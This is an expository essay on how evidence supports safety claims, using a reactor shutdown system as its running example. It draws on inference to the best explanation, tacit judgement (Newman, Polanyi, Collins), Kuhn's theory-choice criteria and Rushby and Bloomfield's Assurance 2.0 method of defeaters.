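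Norton also compares science to an arch, whose stones hold one another up, rather than to a tower. Astronomers use Newton's law of gravity to fit an ellipse to the observed positions of Venus, and the planets' closed elliptical orbits are in turn evidence for the law. Provisional hypotheses serve the same purpose as the scaffolding that holds up an arch during construction, until evidence replaces them. In *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, Norton accepts that such support is circular, but thinks a circle does harm only if it leads to a contradiction or leaves the answer undetermined, and that scientists routinely correct these faults.

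This is a good answer for chemistry, where thousands of results support one another. A safety case for a new system has far fewer. The tests of the shutdown system relied on the specification, and a long run of successes might then make people more confident in the specification. With so few results supporting one another, an error could go unnoticed. Norton concedes that nobody can be sure of having replaced all the scaffolding. He does not regard this as a special problem for his theory, but it may be a serious one for a regulator.

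Davey (2020) thinks Norton treats two separate claims as one. Davey finds a good case for saying that facts license inductions, but not for the further claim that there are no universal rules. In particular, he is not persuaded by Norton's argument that inference to the best explanation could not be such a rule.

### The likeliest explanation and the loveliest

Gilbert Harman introduced the phrase "inference to the best explanation" in a 1965 paper, *The Inference to the Best Explanation*. A detective concludes that the butler did it because this would explain the evidence better than any rival explanation. Harman argued that inductions from "some" to "all" are inferences of the same kind. On this view, an engineer who has seen 200 relief valves open expects the next one to open because she accepts that something common to the batch, such as sound springs, explains the results better than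 luck does. Harman wrote that the better explanation might be simpler, more plausible or less ad hoc, or might explain more. He did not try to make these criteria precise.

Peter Lipton's *Inference to the Best Explanation* (1991, revised in 2004) is the fullest defence of the idea. Lipton distinguished two senses of "best", the *likeliest* explanation, which is most probably true, and the *loveliest*, which would give the most understanding if it were true. The claim that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive power" is very likely but explains almost nothing, while a conspiracy theory may make good sense of many odd details and be very unlikely. Advice to accept the likeliest explanation doesn't help people work out which one that is, so Lipton defended the bolder claim that they use loveliness as a guide to likeliness, and are often right to do so.

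His main example is Ignaz Semmelweis's work in Vienna in the 1840s. Far more women died of childbed fever in one of the hospital's two maternity divisions than in the other. Semmelweis looked for a cause that would explain the difference, so he rejected any that would have affected both divisions equally, such as something in the city's air. Then a colleague died of a similar illness after a scalpel cut him during an autopsy. Medical students came straight from autopsies to the division with more deaths, while midwives staffed the other. Semmelweis concluded that the students were carrying matter from the corpses on their hands. He made them wash in chlorinated lime, and the death rate fell sharply.

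Semmelweis knew where to look because he was searching for an explanation. It is less clear that the loveliness of his hypothesis was itself evidence, because the fall in deaths after the handwashing would have been impressive however he had arrived at the hypothesis. Lipton also worried that loveliness may be subjective and that the loveliest explanation may not be true.

Norton thinks that explanations guide people well only when people know the relevant facts. When astronomers found in the 1920s that more distant galaxies have redder light, they concluded that the galaxies are moving away. Chemists know of no medium that would shift all the colours along the spectrum in the required way. Without that knowledge, dust or gas might seem an equally good explanation. Judgements of simplicity also depend on facts, so scientists who study growth often prefer an exponential curve to a polynomial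 that fits equally well, because exponential functions appear in the laws of growth.

### Two objections from van Fraassen

Bas van Fraassen attacked inference to the best explanation in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989). He argued that people can choose only among the explanations they have thought of, and the best of these may be the best of a bad lot. If the engineers who blamed the timer card for a late response compared it only with a loose cable, they could be right that the card was the better explanation and still miss the true cause.

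Lipton replied that scientists could not rank theories reliably unless their background beliefs were roughly true. They arrived at those beliefs by ranking earlier theories, so he concluded that some of those earlier theories must have been good. This reply may work for a mature science, but it gives little reason to trust one project team's single list of what could go wrong. The team can ask outsiders to extend the list, and can refuse to accept even the best explanation until it is good enough in its own right. Bayesians face the same problem when they consider all the ways a claim could be false.

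Van Fraassen's other objection is that a person who gives hypotheses extra credit for explaining the evidence, over and above what Bayes' rule allows, will have incoherent beliefs. Suppose an assessor is 50 per cent sure that a review of some software will find no faults. If it finds none, Bayes' rule tells her to be 80 per cent confident that the software is sound. But she plans to go to 90 per cent, because soundness would explain the result so well. A bookmaker makes two bets with her before the review:

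- He pays her 80p for a ticket on which she will owe him £1 if the software is sound. If the review finds faults, they cancel the sale.
- He charges her 5p for a ticket that pays her 10p if the review finds no faults.

Both prices are fair by her own probabilities. If the review finds faults, she loses 5p. If it finds none, she now thinks the first ticket is worth 90p and will pay that to buy it back, losing 10p on that ticket. The other ticket pays her 10p but cost her 5p, so she is again 5p down overall.

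Many defenders of explanation, including Lipton, accept Bayes' rule without adding extra credit for explanation. They think explanatory considerations help people arrive at the probabilities used in the rule. In an example from Samir Okasha, a doctor decides a child has torn a ligament rather than pulled a muscle, partly because young children seldom pull muscles and partly because the symptoms are just what a torn ligament would produce. The first reason affects the prior, and the second affects the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis. Norton warns against putting all of a hypothesis's explanatory merit into its prior. Einstein's light quantum explains the photoelectric effect very well but does not explain the interference of light, and a single prior cannot be high for one purpose and low for the other. The doctor's second reason avoids this problem because it concerns a particular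 piece of evidence.

Igor Douven defends the extra credit itself. He argues that the assessor loses money only if she accepts every bet that looks fair on its own, and that she could refuse a series she can see will cost her. In computer simulations of coins with an unknown bias, he also found that a rule with a bonus for the best explanation usually became confident of the true bias sooner than Bayes' rule did. But the bonus can also make people confident of a false hypothesis sooner. This is a bad trade-off in safety work, where overconfidence is usually the more dangerous mistake.

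### A formula for explanatory power

Philosophers have also tried to calculate how well a hypothesis explains something. Jonah Schupbach and Jan Sprenger, in *The Logic of Explanatory Power* (2011), started from the idea that a good explanation makes the evidence less surprising. They listed conditions that a measure of this should satisfy, and proved that only one formula satisfies them all. For a claim C and evidence E, it is

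[P(C | E) − P(C | not-E)] / [P(C | E) + P(C | not-E)].

The score is 1 if C makes E certain, 0 if C makes no difference to E, and −1 if C rules E out.

Suppose a sound program would get a clean report from a static analysis with probability 0.95, and a faulty one with probability 0.2. The assessor whose prior was 0.5 would have a confidence of 0.83 that the program is sound after a clean report, and 0.06 after a bad one. The score is therefore 0.77 / 0.89, or about 0.87. For the assessor whose prior was 0.95, the confidences are 0.99 and 0.54, and the score is only about 0.29. This assessor already expected a clean report, so the hypothesis could remove little surprise. The score makes sense as a measure of explanation, but it does not measure support separately from prior confidence, since the likelihood ratio was 4.75 for both assessors.

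Schupbach tested the formula in an experiment with balls drawn from urns and found that it matched people's judgements of explanations better than its rivals did. Vincenzo Crupi and Katya Tentori objected to some of the formula's consequences and derived another from different conditions, so there is no agreed measure. Both formulas require the user to supply the probabilities.

The user also has to decide whether C explains E at all. Schupbach and Sprenger assume that it does, and measure only how well. Without that assumption, "this system has a tendency to pass these 4,600 tests" would get the maximum score as an explanation of the passes. So would any other hypothesis that makes the passes certain, including some that imply the system is unsafe.

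### Why did the shutdown system pass every test?

One explanation of the 4,600 successes is that the software is sound. Another is that it contains a fault in code that the tests never reached. Perhaps a few instructions run only when one temperature sensor is out of service and the other two disagree, and the simulator never produced that combination. Both explanations make a clean record certain, so both score 1 on the formula, and the record supports them equally.

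Suppose an assessor starts with a confidence of 0.90 that the software is sound, 0.05 that it has a fault the tests would reach and almost certainly reveal, and 0.05 that it has a fault they would not reach. The clean record practically eliminates the reachable fault. Her confidence that the software is sound rises to 0.90 / 0.95, or about 0.947, and her confidence in the unreached fault rises in the same proportion, to about 0.053. Another 4,600 tests from the same simulator would leave both figures unchanged.

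*Inference to the Best Explanation* (2024), a handout from Norton's course on theories of confirmation, describes how scientists eliminate a rival explanation. Either the evidence contradicts it, perhaps together with background facts, or it depends on assumptions for which nobody has evidence. So far neither is true of the unreached fault. The assessor needs evidence predicted by only one of the two explanations.

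| Further evidence | If the software is sound | If there is a fault in an unreached part |
|---|---|---|
| More tests from the same simulator | All succeed | All succeed |
| A log of which instructions ran during the tests | May or may not show a gap | Shows a gap |
| Tests aimed at the gap | All succeed | Some probably fail |

If the log shows that every instruction ran, it contradicts this rival explanation. Suppose instead that the log shows a gap, and that she thought there was an even chance of a gap if the software was sound. The odds in favour of sound software then fall from 18:1 to 9:1, and her confidence returns to 0.90, where it was before the first test.

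The developer now runs 50 tests aimed at the gap, and all succeed. If a fault there would spoil 1 response in 10, the chance of 50 successes despite the fault would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, and her confidence that the software is sound would rise from 0.90 to more than 0.999. The 50 tests would then have raised her confidence far more than the original 4,600 did. But if the fault would spoil only 1 response in 1,000, 50 tests would miss it about 95 per cent of the time, and her confidence would hardly change.

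Bayes' rule does not determine which of these figures she should use. To choose, she would have to find out what the untested instructions do. If they select the higher of two readings, a mistake would probably show up quickly. If they perform a long calculation that goes wrong only for a few unusual values, 50 tests are far too few. The same worry applies to instructions that did run, since the tests may not have tried the values that matter. A program with 30 independent two-way choices has more than a billion possible routes through it. Tests that followed only two of those routes could still produce a log in which both options of every choice had run.

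## The view that support is partly a matter of tacit judgement

An experienced engineer might read the untested instructions in the shutdown system and decide within minutes that 50 tests are too few, yet be unable to name a rule she had followed. Some philosophers think that weighing evidence always involves judgements like this, whose grounds people cannot fully state. They accept logic and calculation but think that a trained person has to supply something the formulas leave out. They argue variously that every rule needs someone to apply it, that the criteria for a good theory conflict, and that skilled people perceive more than they can describe.

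### Newman's illative sense and Duhem's good sense

The Victorian theologian John Henry Newman used the term "illative sense" for the ability to judge when an argument is good enough ("illation" is an old word for inference). In *The Illative Sense*, a chapter of his *Grammar of Assent* (1870), he compared it to the practical wisdom that Aristotle thought moral decisions require. He thought people develop it through practice and only for particular subjects, so a good judge of historical evidence may be a poor judge of philosophy. On this view, an inspector who has spent twenty years working with pumps and valves might have no such sense for software.

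The book's section *Informal Inference* describes the kind of evidence people use this sense to judge. Newman thought that people usually become certain of a fact through many independent probabilities, each too slight to prove anything alone, and together too numerous to set out as a formal argument. For example, people in Britain are certain that it is an island. Maps show it, nobody denies it and the country's history presupposes it. But few of them have sailed round it, and their certainty seems to exceed any reasons they could list.

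A Bayesian can explain part of this. Ten independent pieces of evidence, each three times as probable if a claim is true as if it is false, multiply the odds on the claim by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. But somebody has to judge whether the pieces are independent. Newman raised this difficulty when he asked how we know that we do not all believe Great Britain is an island on one another's word. The same doubt applies to the shutdown system, because its tests, analysis and development process all relied on one specification.

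Newman was not a Bayesian. He disagreed with John Locke's view that assent comes in degrees, from full assurance down to distrust, and thought that people either assent to a claim or do not. The Gifford lecture *Degrees of Assent* examines his criticisms of Locke's view. Someone who prefers degrees of confidence can still accept Newman's account of how people weigh evidence.

In 1906, the French physicist Pierre Duhem called a similar ability "good sense". He argued that an experiment always tests a group of hypotheses, so a failed prediction shows that at least one of them is wrong but not which. Suppose the shutdown system responds late in its next test. The fault could be in the software, the timer, the simulator or the way the testers measured the delay. One engineer might adjust the simulator while another wants to redesign the software, and neither would be contradicting logic.

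Duhem thought that good sense would eventually favour one side of a scientific dispute. Jean-Baptiste Biot defended the theory that light consists of particles by adding one correction after another. He gave up when Léon Foucault showed that light travels faster in air than in water, although logic alone did not compel him to. Duhem admitted that reasons of this kind are vague and that some people see them sooner than others. Ivanova (2010), in *Pierre Duhem's Good Sense as a guide to Theory Choice*, interprets good sense as an attempt to explain how scientists can be rational without following rules. Duhem's account is little help to a reviewer during a dispute, when both sides claim good sense and the outcome that might show who was right is still years away.

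### Every rule needs someone to apply it

Newman observed that a treatise on ethics can supply rules and examples, "but who is to apply them to a particular case?" A rule for applying those rules would raise the same question.

Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) makes a related point about logic, that adding premises cannot replace the step of drawing a conclusion. Carroll's example was a triangle, but the point also applies to a safety system's timing. Suppose an inspector accepts that the system's three stages together take at most 9 milliseconds (A) and that passing data between them adds at most 1 millisecond (B), but does not yet accept that the system responds within 10 milliseconds (Z). The developer points out that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The inspector accepts this as a further premise, C, but still does not accept Z. The developer now needs D,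 that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The inspector will never reach Z if he keeps turning the step into another premise, so at some point he has to draw the conclusion.

Ludwig Wittgenstein, in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), imagined a pupil who has learned to add 2 repeatedly. On reaching 1,000, the pupil writes 1,004 and 1,008, and believes he is going on in the same way. The teacher can explain the rule again, but the pupil can misunderstand the explanation too. Wittgenstein concluded that people must be able to follow a rule without first interpreting it, and that they learn to do so through training in a shared practice. Test procedures raise the same problem. If a procedure counts a shutdown as successful when the control rods are "fully inserted", a tester has to decide whether a rod that reaches the bottom and bounces counts as fully inserted. The engineers can add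 a definition that covers bouncing, but it will have its own borderline cases.

This argument is sound, but it applies to arithmetic as much as to safety cases. Anyone who multiplies follows rules that no further rule forces them to follow, yet engineers who calculate how many tests a claim of 1 in 1,000 needs all get about 4,600. The regress shows that people must accept some step without further argument, but not that the step is large or that competent people will take it differently. Support could still be measurable as length is, even though every use of a ruler ends with somebody seeing where the mark falls. Whether judging support resembles reading a ruler could be tested by measuring how far trained assessors agree.

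### Criteria that conflict

In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977), the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn gave a reason to expect disagreement even among competent people. He listed five criteria for a good scientific theory: accuracy, consistency with itself and with other accepted theories, broad scope, simplicity, and fruitfulness in leading to new findings. He agreed with the traditional view that these criteria are vital to scientists' choices, but said that each is imprecise and that they often conflict.

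The theory that burning consumes oxygen explained the weights that chemists measured. The older theory, that burning things release a substance called phlogiston, didn't explain those weights, but it did explain why metals resemble one another more than their ores do. Each theory was more accurate about something, so chemists had to decide which kind of accuracy mattered more. Copernicus's astronomy conflicted with the physics of its day, in which the earth was stationary. It explained the rough pattern of the planets' movements more simply than Ptolemy's did, using one circle for each planet instead of two, but it made calculating a planet's position no simpler.

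Kuhn concluded that the criteria guide scientists' choices without determining them, so two scientists who accept all five can reasonably choose different theories. He called the criteria "values", meaning standards for a good theory rather than moral values. Critics accused him of reducing science to "mob psychology", but he thought the collective judgement of trained scientists was the best criterion available. In notes for a 2011 University of Pittsburgh seminar, Norton called the paper "deeply flawed" and asked whether an appeal to values answers the charge that Kuhn gives theory choices no factual grounding. In *Realism and the Epistemic Objectivity of Science*, Howard Sankey demands more grounding than Kuhn does, defending scientific norms as reliable means of reaching the truth, but he accepts that scientists must still judge how relevant and important each norm is.

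A mathematical result makes the problem look worse. Suppose an engineer uses three criteria to rank three competing explanations of a late response: a faulty timer card, a rare coincidence of signals and an error in the simulator.

| Criterion | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with the test records | card | coincidence | simulator |
| Simplicity | coincidence | simulator | card |
| Consistency with what is known of the equipment | simulator | card | coincidence |

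Two of the three criteria rank the card above the coincidence, two rank the coincidence above the simulator, and two rank the simulator above the card, so counting criteria gives no winner. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem extends beyond counting. He considered methods that combine any set of rankings into one overall ranking, place one option above another whenever every criterion does, and compare two options only by how the criteria rank those two. When there are at least three options, any such method lets a single criterion decide every time. *Objectivity, Ambiguity, and Theory Choice* (Marcoci and Nguyen, 2019) recounts how Samir Okasha applied this theorem to Kuhn's criteria.

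The theorem assumes that the criteria supply only rankings. Bayes' rule avoids the theorem by putting everything on one numerical scale. Wesley Salmon proposed the rule in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes* as a reply to Kuhn, who had asked whether all rational scientists use the same algorithm. Salmon answered that they could all use Bayes' rule and still disagree, because they enter different numbers. Consistency and simplicity, for example, affect how plausible a theory is before the test, so a theory that contradicts well-established laws starts with a low prior.

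Salmon did not think another formula could supply these numbers. Simplicity counts in a theory's favour in physics, but a psychologist might reasonably find Freud's account of slips of the tongue too simple, since a six-year-old who asks for help cutting up her "meef" has probably just merged "meat" and "beef". Specialists learn how much simplicity to expect in their field, and Salmon wrote that the experience behind such judgements is too rich to spell out. In *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, Good (1950) had already described his theory as applying precise rules to subjective judgements. Support can therefore be calculated even when criteria conflict, provided that someone can judge the inputs.

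### Knowing more than one can tell

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi thought that people cannot put some judgements into words, however hard they try. He put the idea best-known to readers in *The Tacit Dimension*: "we can know more than we can tell". Polanyi (1962) gives many examples in *Tacit Knowing*. People can ride a bicycle without knowing how they keep their balance, and recognise a friend without being able to describe the face well enough for a stranger to pick it out. Witnesses could assemble a likeness from the British police's file of 550 slides of eyes, chins and other features, but the likeness was only one clue among others. The spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognised him only in a film of him walking.

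Polanyi explained this by distinguishing two ways of being aware of something: attending to it, and relying on it while attending to something else. A doctor attends to the patient's illness while relying on the patient's colour, breathing and many other signs. If she concentrates on one sign, she may no longer see the pattern they form. Studying the signs separately can still improve her skill if she then puts them back together. But Polanyi thought analysis could never replace the skill, because it produces only maxims, which take skill to apply.

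That last step repeats the regress of rules and has the same limits. His evidence from perception is more distinctive. In one experiment he cites, psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave an electric shock after some of them. People began to anticipate the shock when they saw those syllables, but named the wrong ones when questioned. This is good evidence that people can use information they cannot report, but weaker evidence that nobody could report it, since the psychologists knew which syllables brought a shock.

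Tacit judgement can also be wrong in ways that are hard to correct. Polanyi describes a room, designed by Adelbert Ames, that looks normal from one position but is skewed. A boy in one corner looks taller than a man in the other. Knowing about the trick does not usually make the illusion disappear, though tapping the walls with a stick can. People who have seen fewer ordinary rooms are less susceptible. An inspector's experience with hundreds of conventional shutdown systems may likewise cause her to see a new one as normal when it isn't.

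### Judgements nobody has stated and judgements nobody can state

The sociologist Harry Collins distinguished several things that people call tacit. In the early 1970s he studied laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. None succeeded using published papers alone, and those that succeeded had contact with people who already had a working laser. A certain electrical lead had to be short, but some successful builders had not realised that this mattered. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins calls knowledge like this *relational*. People have not stated it, perhaps because they want to keep it secret, don't know that others lack it, or haven't noticed it themselves, but they could state it once someone found the right question to ask.

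*Somatic* tacit knowledge depends on human bodies and brains. Physicists can state the knowledge needed to balance a bicycle as equations, and engineers can build machines that use them, but a rider cannot solve them fast enough to stay upright. Riding in traffic also requires *collective* tacit knowledge, such as knowing when a driver's glance means it is safe to go. This knowledge belongs to a community and changes with it, so Collins thought people could acquire it only by taking part in the community's life.

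Much of what safety assessors leave unsaid is probably relational, meaning that they could state it but haven't. An assessor may distrust a simulator because its signals lack the interference that real pumps cause, but not write this down because her colleagues already know it. A reviewer can reasonably insist that she state it. An engineer who hears that a bearing sounds wrong has somatic knowledge, and a microphone and some analysis might detect the same fault. By contrast, inspectors learn what a regulator will accept as a "robust" justification from past cases and from one another, and a written definition would be out of date once they met a new kind of system. For such judgements, a regulator can still publish worked examples and check whether inspectors agree about them.

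### Copying a judgement that nobody can explain

A statistical model can reproduce a person's judgement even when the person cannot state the rule behind it. In 1968, the psychologists Paul Hoffman, Paul Slovic and Leonard Rorer gave nine radiologists descriptions of imaginary stomach ulcers in terms of seven signs, and asked how likely each ulcer was to be malignant. A formula that added up a weight for each sign could reproduce most of each radiologist's answers. The radiologists did not have to find the signs on an X-ray, which might be the hardest part to describe. But modern image classifiers learn directly from pixels, so nobody has to list the signs.

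This is a strong reply to anyone who infers from Polanyi's examples that no formula could do what a skilled person does. A model would also supply the "common measure between mind and mind" that Newman thought the illative sense could not, because two assessors who enter the same data will get the same answer. Newman illustrated the lack of such a measure with a quarrel among historians. Barthold Niebuhr claimed he could work out facts about early Rome that no witness had recorded, as a good geographer can fill in a map. Sir George Lewis objected that a historian may not simply claim a "second-sight" that others lack.

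A reviewer who receives only a model's score is in much the same position as Lewis. Suppose a model trained on inspectors' past decisions gives the shutdown case a score of 0.8. If the developer changes the inputs one at a time, the reviewer can learn that the score depends mostly on the length of the test series. She does not know whether it should depend on that, or whether the model has copied the inspectors' habit of being impressed by large numbers. She also cannot tell whether the past cases resemble this one closely enough. If the system has an arrangement of sensors that no earlier system had, the model may have no input for it. A human expert who cannot explain her verdict leaves some of the same questions open, but the reviewer can at least ask her about the sensors.

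### What an assessor of the shutdown system has to judge

**Whether the tests resemble real demands.** Polanyi notes that any two instances of a law differ in every particular. A simulated pipe break differs from a real one in many ways, and the assessor has to decide which matter. The temperature of the cables might matter, for example, but the colour of the cabinet does not. Plant recordings help only once somebody has chosen a feature to compare, such as noise. An assessor who has seen many recordings may find a simulated signal "too clean" before she can explain why. If engineers then discover that real signals briefly drop out when a pump starts, they can add dropouts to the simulator and repeat the tests. Her suspicion is then a side claim supported by evidence, but she still has to judge that no other difference matters.

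**Whether the list of hazards is complete.** Duhem wrote that "the physicist is never sure he has exhausted all the imaginable assumptions", and a safety engineer likewise can't be sure of having listed every hazard. A calculation can give a rough estimate of how many are missing. Suppose one team lists 40 hazards, another independently lists 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The second team found 60 per cent of the first team's hazards. If it found the same share of all hazards, there are about 50 in total. The two lists together contain 46, so about 4 are missing. But hazards that one team finds hard to imagine are probably hard for the other too, especially if both trained in the same industry. More than 4 are therefore probably missing, and the calculation can't show how many more.

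Bayesians call the possibility missing from such lists the "catchall" hypothesis, which says that nobody has yet thought of the right explanation. Salmon recounts Abner Shimony's proposal that scientists should give it a fairly high prior. But nobody knows how probable the evidence would be if the catchall were true. That probability drops out of the ratio when scientists only want to compare two theories, but a regulator needs it to work out how likely the system is to be safe. Comparing the safety claim with the listed alternatives doesn't tell her that.

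Newman thought that people judge an argument partly by the intellectual and moral character of the person who makes it. Duhem thought that vanity makes physicists too lenient towards their own theories. The developer of the shutdown system also has money at stake. An inspector judging whether the developer's account is candid might notice that the engineers volunteer their failed experiments, or that they answer questions about aborted test runs a little too smoothly.

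Such an impression may be impossible to put into a sentence E for use in Bayes' rule. Jeffrey, a Bayesian himself, accepted that this happens much of the time. He let experience change a probability directly and then worked out the consequences. Suppose the inspector's confidence that the system meets its target would be 0.95 if she knew the developer was candid and 0.6 if she knew it was not. Before a meeting she is 90 per cent sure that the developer is candid, so her confidence in the system is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.6, or about 0.92. After the meeting she is only 60 per cent sure, and her confidence in the system falls to 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.81. Jeffrey's rule calculates her new confidence in the system from her revised confidence in the developer's candour, but it does not show whether the meeting justified that revision.

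She can test her suspicion by choosing 30 test records at random and comparing them with the computer's original logs. If the developer had altered one record in ten, the sample would include at least one altered record about 96 per cent of the time. The comparison would not reveal runs that the developer had deleted from both the records and the logs, so she would still have to judge whether these engineers would delete runs.

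## The view that steps should be deductive and doubts listed and answered

An inspector who suspects that a project's engineers have deleted test runs can write that suspicion into the safety case, next to the claim it casts doubt on. Some engineers have built methods around recording such doubts. They accept that people have to judge evidence, but they want every judgement marked in the argument so that others can find and challenge it. Several also want the steps between those judgements to be purely deductive.

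### Judge the evidence first, then reason from it

Rushby (2015), in *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments*, distinguishes evidential steps, which lead from evidence to a claim, from reasoning steps, which lead from claims to further claims. An evidential step might lead from a test report to the claim that the system responded correctly to 4,600 simulated demands. Rushby proposes that assessors weigh the evidence for each of the lowest claims and, if its weight passes some threshold, accept the claim as a "settled fact". Accepted claims then serve as premises for the reasoning steps, which must all be deductive. The argument still falls short of proof, but all its uncertainty lies in the evidential steps.

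One possible threshold comes from criminal law, where a court might convict only on evidence that would be very likely if the defendant were guilty and unlikely otherwise. Confirmation measures such as the likelihood ratio express the same idea. Rushby thinks the final decision is a human judgement, so he doesn't insist on numbers, but he believes experiments with numbers can train that judgement.

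In one of his models, which uses invented figures, a correct system passes its tests 98.5 per cent of the time and an incorrect one still passes 33 per cent of the time, partly because of a poor "oracle", the means by which testers tell a right response from a wrong one. If reviewers first check whether the specification is testable, and testing goes ahead only when they are confident that it is, an incorrect system passes only 13 per cent of the time. A pass is then about seven times as probable for a correct system as for an incorrect one, up from three times. An assessor who has experimented with such a model knows to ask about the oracle before accepting a test report.

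The threshold can also vary with the stakes. DO-178C, the guideline for airliner software, cuts its 71 objectives to 26 at the lowest of its four main levels. Rushby would let developers of less critical software offer less evidence for a claim, but not drop a claim that a deduction needs, because the conclusion would no longer follow.

Treating claims as settled can hide how doubts add up. If a case rests on 20 independent claims and each is 99 per cent probable, the probability that all of them are true is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent. The philosopher Henry Kyburg gave an extreme example in 1961. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9 per cent chance of losing. Someone who accepts all 1,000 claims as settled can deduce that no ticket will win. A valid deduction can have an improbable conclusion even when each of its many premises is highly probable.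 An assessor who uses Rushby's method therefore needs a separate way to track the total doubt.

### Turning an inductive step into a deductive one

The case for the shutdown system might contain a step with these two subclaims:

- the program does what its specification requires;
- the computer and the control rods carry out whatever the program orders.

From these two claims the developer concludes that the system shuts the reactor down whenever temperature or pressure passes its safe limit. The step is inductive, because the specification might give a wrong limit for some rare operating state. To make it deductive, the developer adds a side claim that, in every operating state, the specification requires a shutdown whenever temperature or pressure passes its safe limit. If the pressure then passes its limit in any state, the specification requires a shutdown, the program orders one and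 the rods drop, so nobody can consistently accept all three claims and reject the conclusion.

In Rushby's account, an inductive step has the form "p₁ and p₂ suggest c". Adding a missing assumption a would turn it into the deductive step "a and p₁ and p₂ imply c". If nobody can imagine such an assumption, he thinks the original step was fallacious.

The 4,600 tests are harder to convert. A system that misses the target could still pass 4,600 perfectly realistic tests by luck, so no side claim about realism makes the successes *entail* a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, handle a similar example by writing the statistical uncertainty into the claim. For the shutdown system, the claim would be that the tests demonstrate the target to 99 per cent confidence, in the statistician's sense. That follows from 4,600 successes, given a side claim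 that the assumptions behind the calculation hold. Bloomfield and Rushby also changed the description of the evidence from "passed N tests" to N successive demands without a failure and no other failures observed, because almost any system will eventually pass N tests if its failures along the way don't count.

Rushby gives two reasons for requiring deductive steps. The first is that safety cases are too large for anyone to grasp as a whole, and an assessor can check a deductive step without looking at the rest of the case. An inductive step leaves a gap between its premises and its conclusion. He argues that either the gap is insignificant, and the developer could have called the step deductive, or something elsewhere in the case deals with the gap, and the assessor has to find it. The second reason is that nobody can estimate how large the gap is. Developers who knew anything about the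 missing assumption would have a duty to state it, so if they haven't stated it, they must know nothing about it.

His argument about estimation is too strong, because people can sometimes estimate the size of a gap without knowing what is in it. Comparing two teams' lists of hazards gives a rough count of those that both missed. A regulator could also look up how often similar specifications have turned out to be wrong. The argument about checking one step at a time is better, although it doesn't cover developers who think a gap is small but not negligible and are willing to say how small.

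### How Assurance 2.0 builds a case

Bloomfield and Rushby turned these ideas into a method called Assurance 2.0. It allows only five types of step, because they observed that developers who could draw any step were bewildered by the choice.

| Type of step | Example from the shutdown system | Side claim |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion makes a vague claim precise | "Reliable enough" becomes "fails on at most 1 demand in 1,000" | The plant is safe enough at that rate |
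| Substitution replaces a claim with one about something else | "The installed program meets the specification" rests on "the analysed program meets it" | The two programs are identical |
| Decomposition splits a claim into parts | "Responds to every cause of shutdown" becomes one claim about temperature and one about pressure | Nothing else calls for a shutdown, and the two functions do not interfere |
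| Calculation works out one value from others | "Responds within 10 milliseconds" follows from the times of the three stages | Passing data adds at most 1 millisecond |
| Evidence incorporation connects a claim to evidence | "The analysis found no departure from the specification" rests on the analysts' report | The report is complete and concerns this version |

Evidence normally enters an argument in two stages. An evidence incorporation step establishes "something measured", and a substitution step leads from there to "something useful". Bloomfield and Rushby show why the difference matters with an example from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. But the measurements covered only planes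 that had survived. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that planes with heavy engine damage had mostly not returned, so the engines needed the armour. A side claim for the substitution step would have to state that the returning planes were typical of all planes. Writing this down would not guarantee that the developer noticed the error, but it would let a reviewer challenge the assumption.

Bloomfield and Rushby call their style of reasoning "natural language deductivism". The argument is in ordinary language and has the form of a proof, but its premises are only reasonable or plausible, and so its conclusion is too. The philosopher Trudy Govier introduced the label to criticize people who treat everyday arguments as deductive, when many rely on weaker kinds of support. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that a safety case is not an everyday argument, and they adopt the label "with pride".

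A software tool called Clarissa can check that the claims in a case connect properly, from the evidence up to the main claim. It cannot check whether the claims make sense or whether a step is deductive, so people have to judge that by reading the written justification for each step. Bloomfield and Rushby want large parts of a case to come from templates that experts have examined in advance, for standard topics such as what static analysis can establish. The experts who approve a template would then do some of the judging that otherwise falls to the assessor of each system, although the assessor would still have to decide whether the template fits.

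The finished case has to meet the standard of "indefeasible" justification, which means assessors must be confident that no credible new information would change the conclusion. Known doubts may remain if assessors have examined them and are sure they would not change the decision. Bloomfield and Rushby also use this standard to determine when developers and assessors can stop work.

Indefeasibility is a sensible aim, but it is difficult to recognise. An inspector can know who looked for doubts and how hard they looked, but she cannot confirm that they missed none. Two inspectors reviewing the same finished case could therefore disagree about whether to stop looking, and the definition would not settle the disagreement.

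### Searching for defeaters

Assurance 2.0 deals with this problem most directly through its search for doubts. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) sets out the rules. Anybody can attach a doubt, called a defeater, to any claim, step or piece of evidence, and it can start as vaguely as "I think there is something wrong here". Until somebody deals with it, the claim it affects counts as "unsupported", and so does every claim that depends on that one, up to the top claim.

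Suppose a reviewer of the shutdown case attaches a defeater to the claim that simulated demands match real ones, because the simulator leaves out the dropouts that occur when a pump starts. If the defeater stands, the developer has to change the tests, and perhaps the system. The developer might answer that a circuit in front of the computer bridges any gap shorter than a tenth of a second, so the dropouts never reach the program. This answer is a defeater of the defeater. The reviewer can attack it too, for example by asking for the longest dropout on record. If the answer holds up, the original claim stands, and the exchange stays in the file for anyone who later has the same doubt.

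Defeaters can also reveal that a claim is ambiguous. Bloomfield and colleagues describe an electrician who argues that a new light is OK because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are OK. A doubter points out that any of them might work today but wear out soon. The best response is to rewrite the main claim, because "OK" meant only "OK now" and the customer presumably wants the light to keep working.

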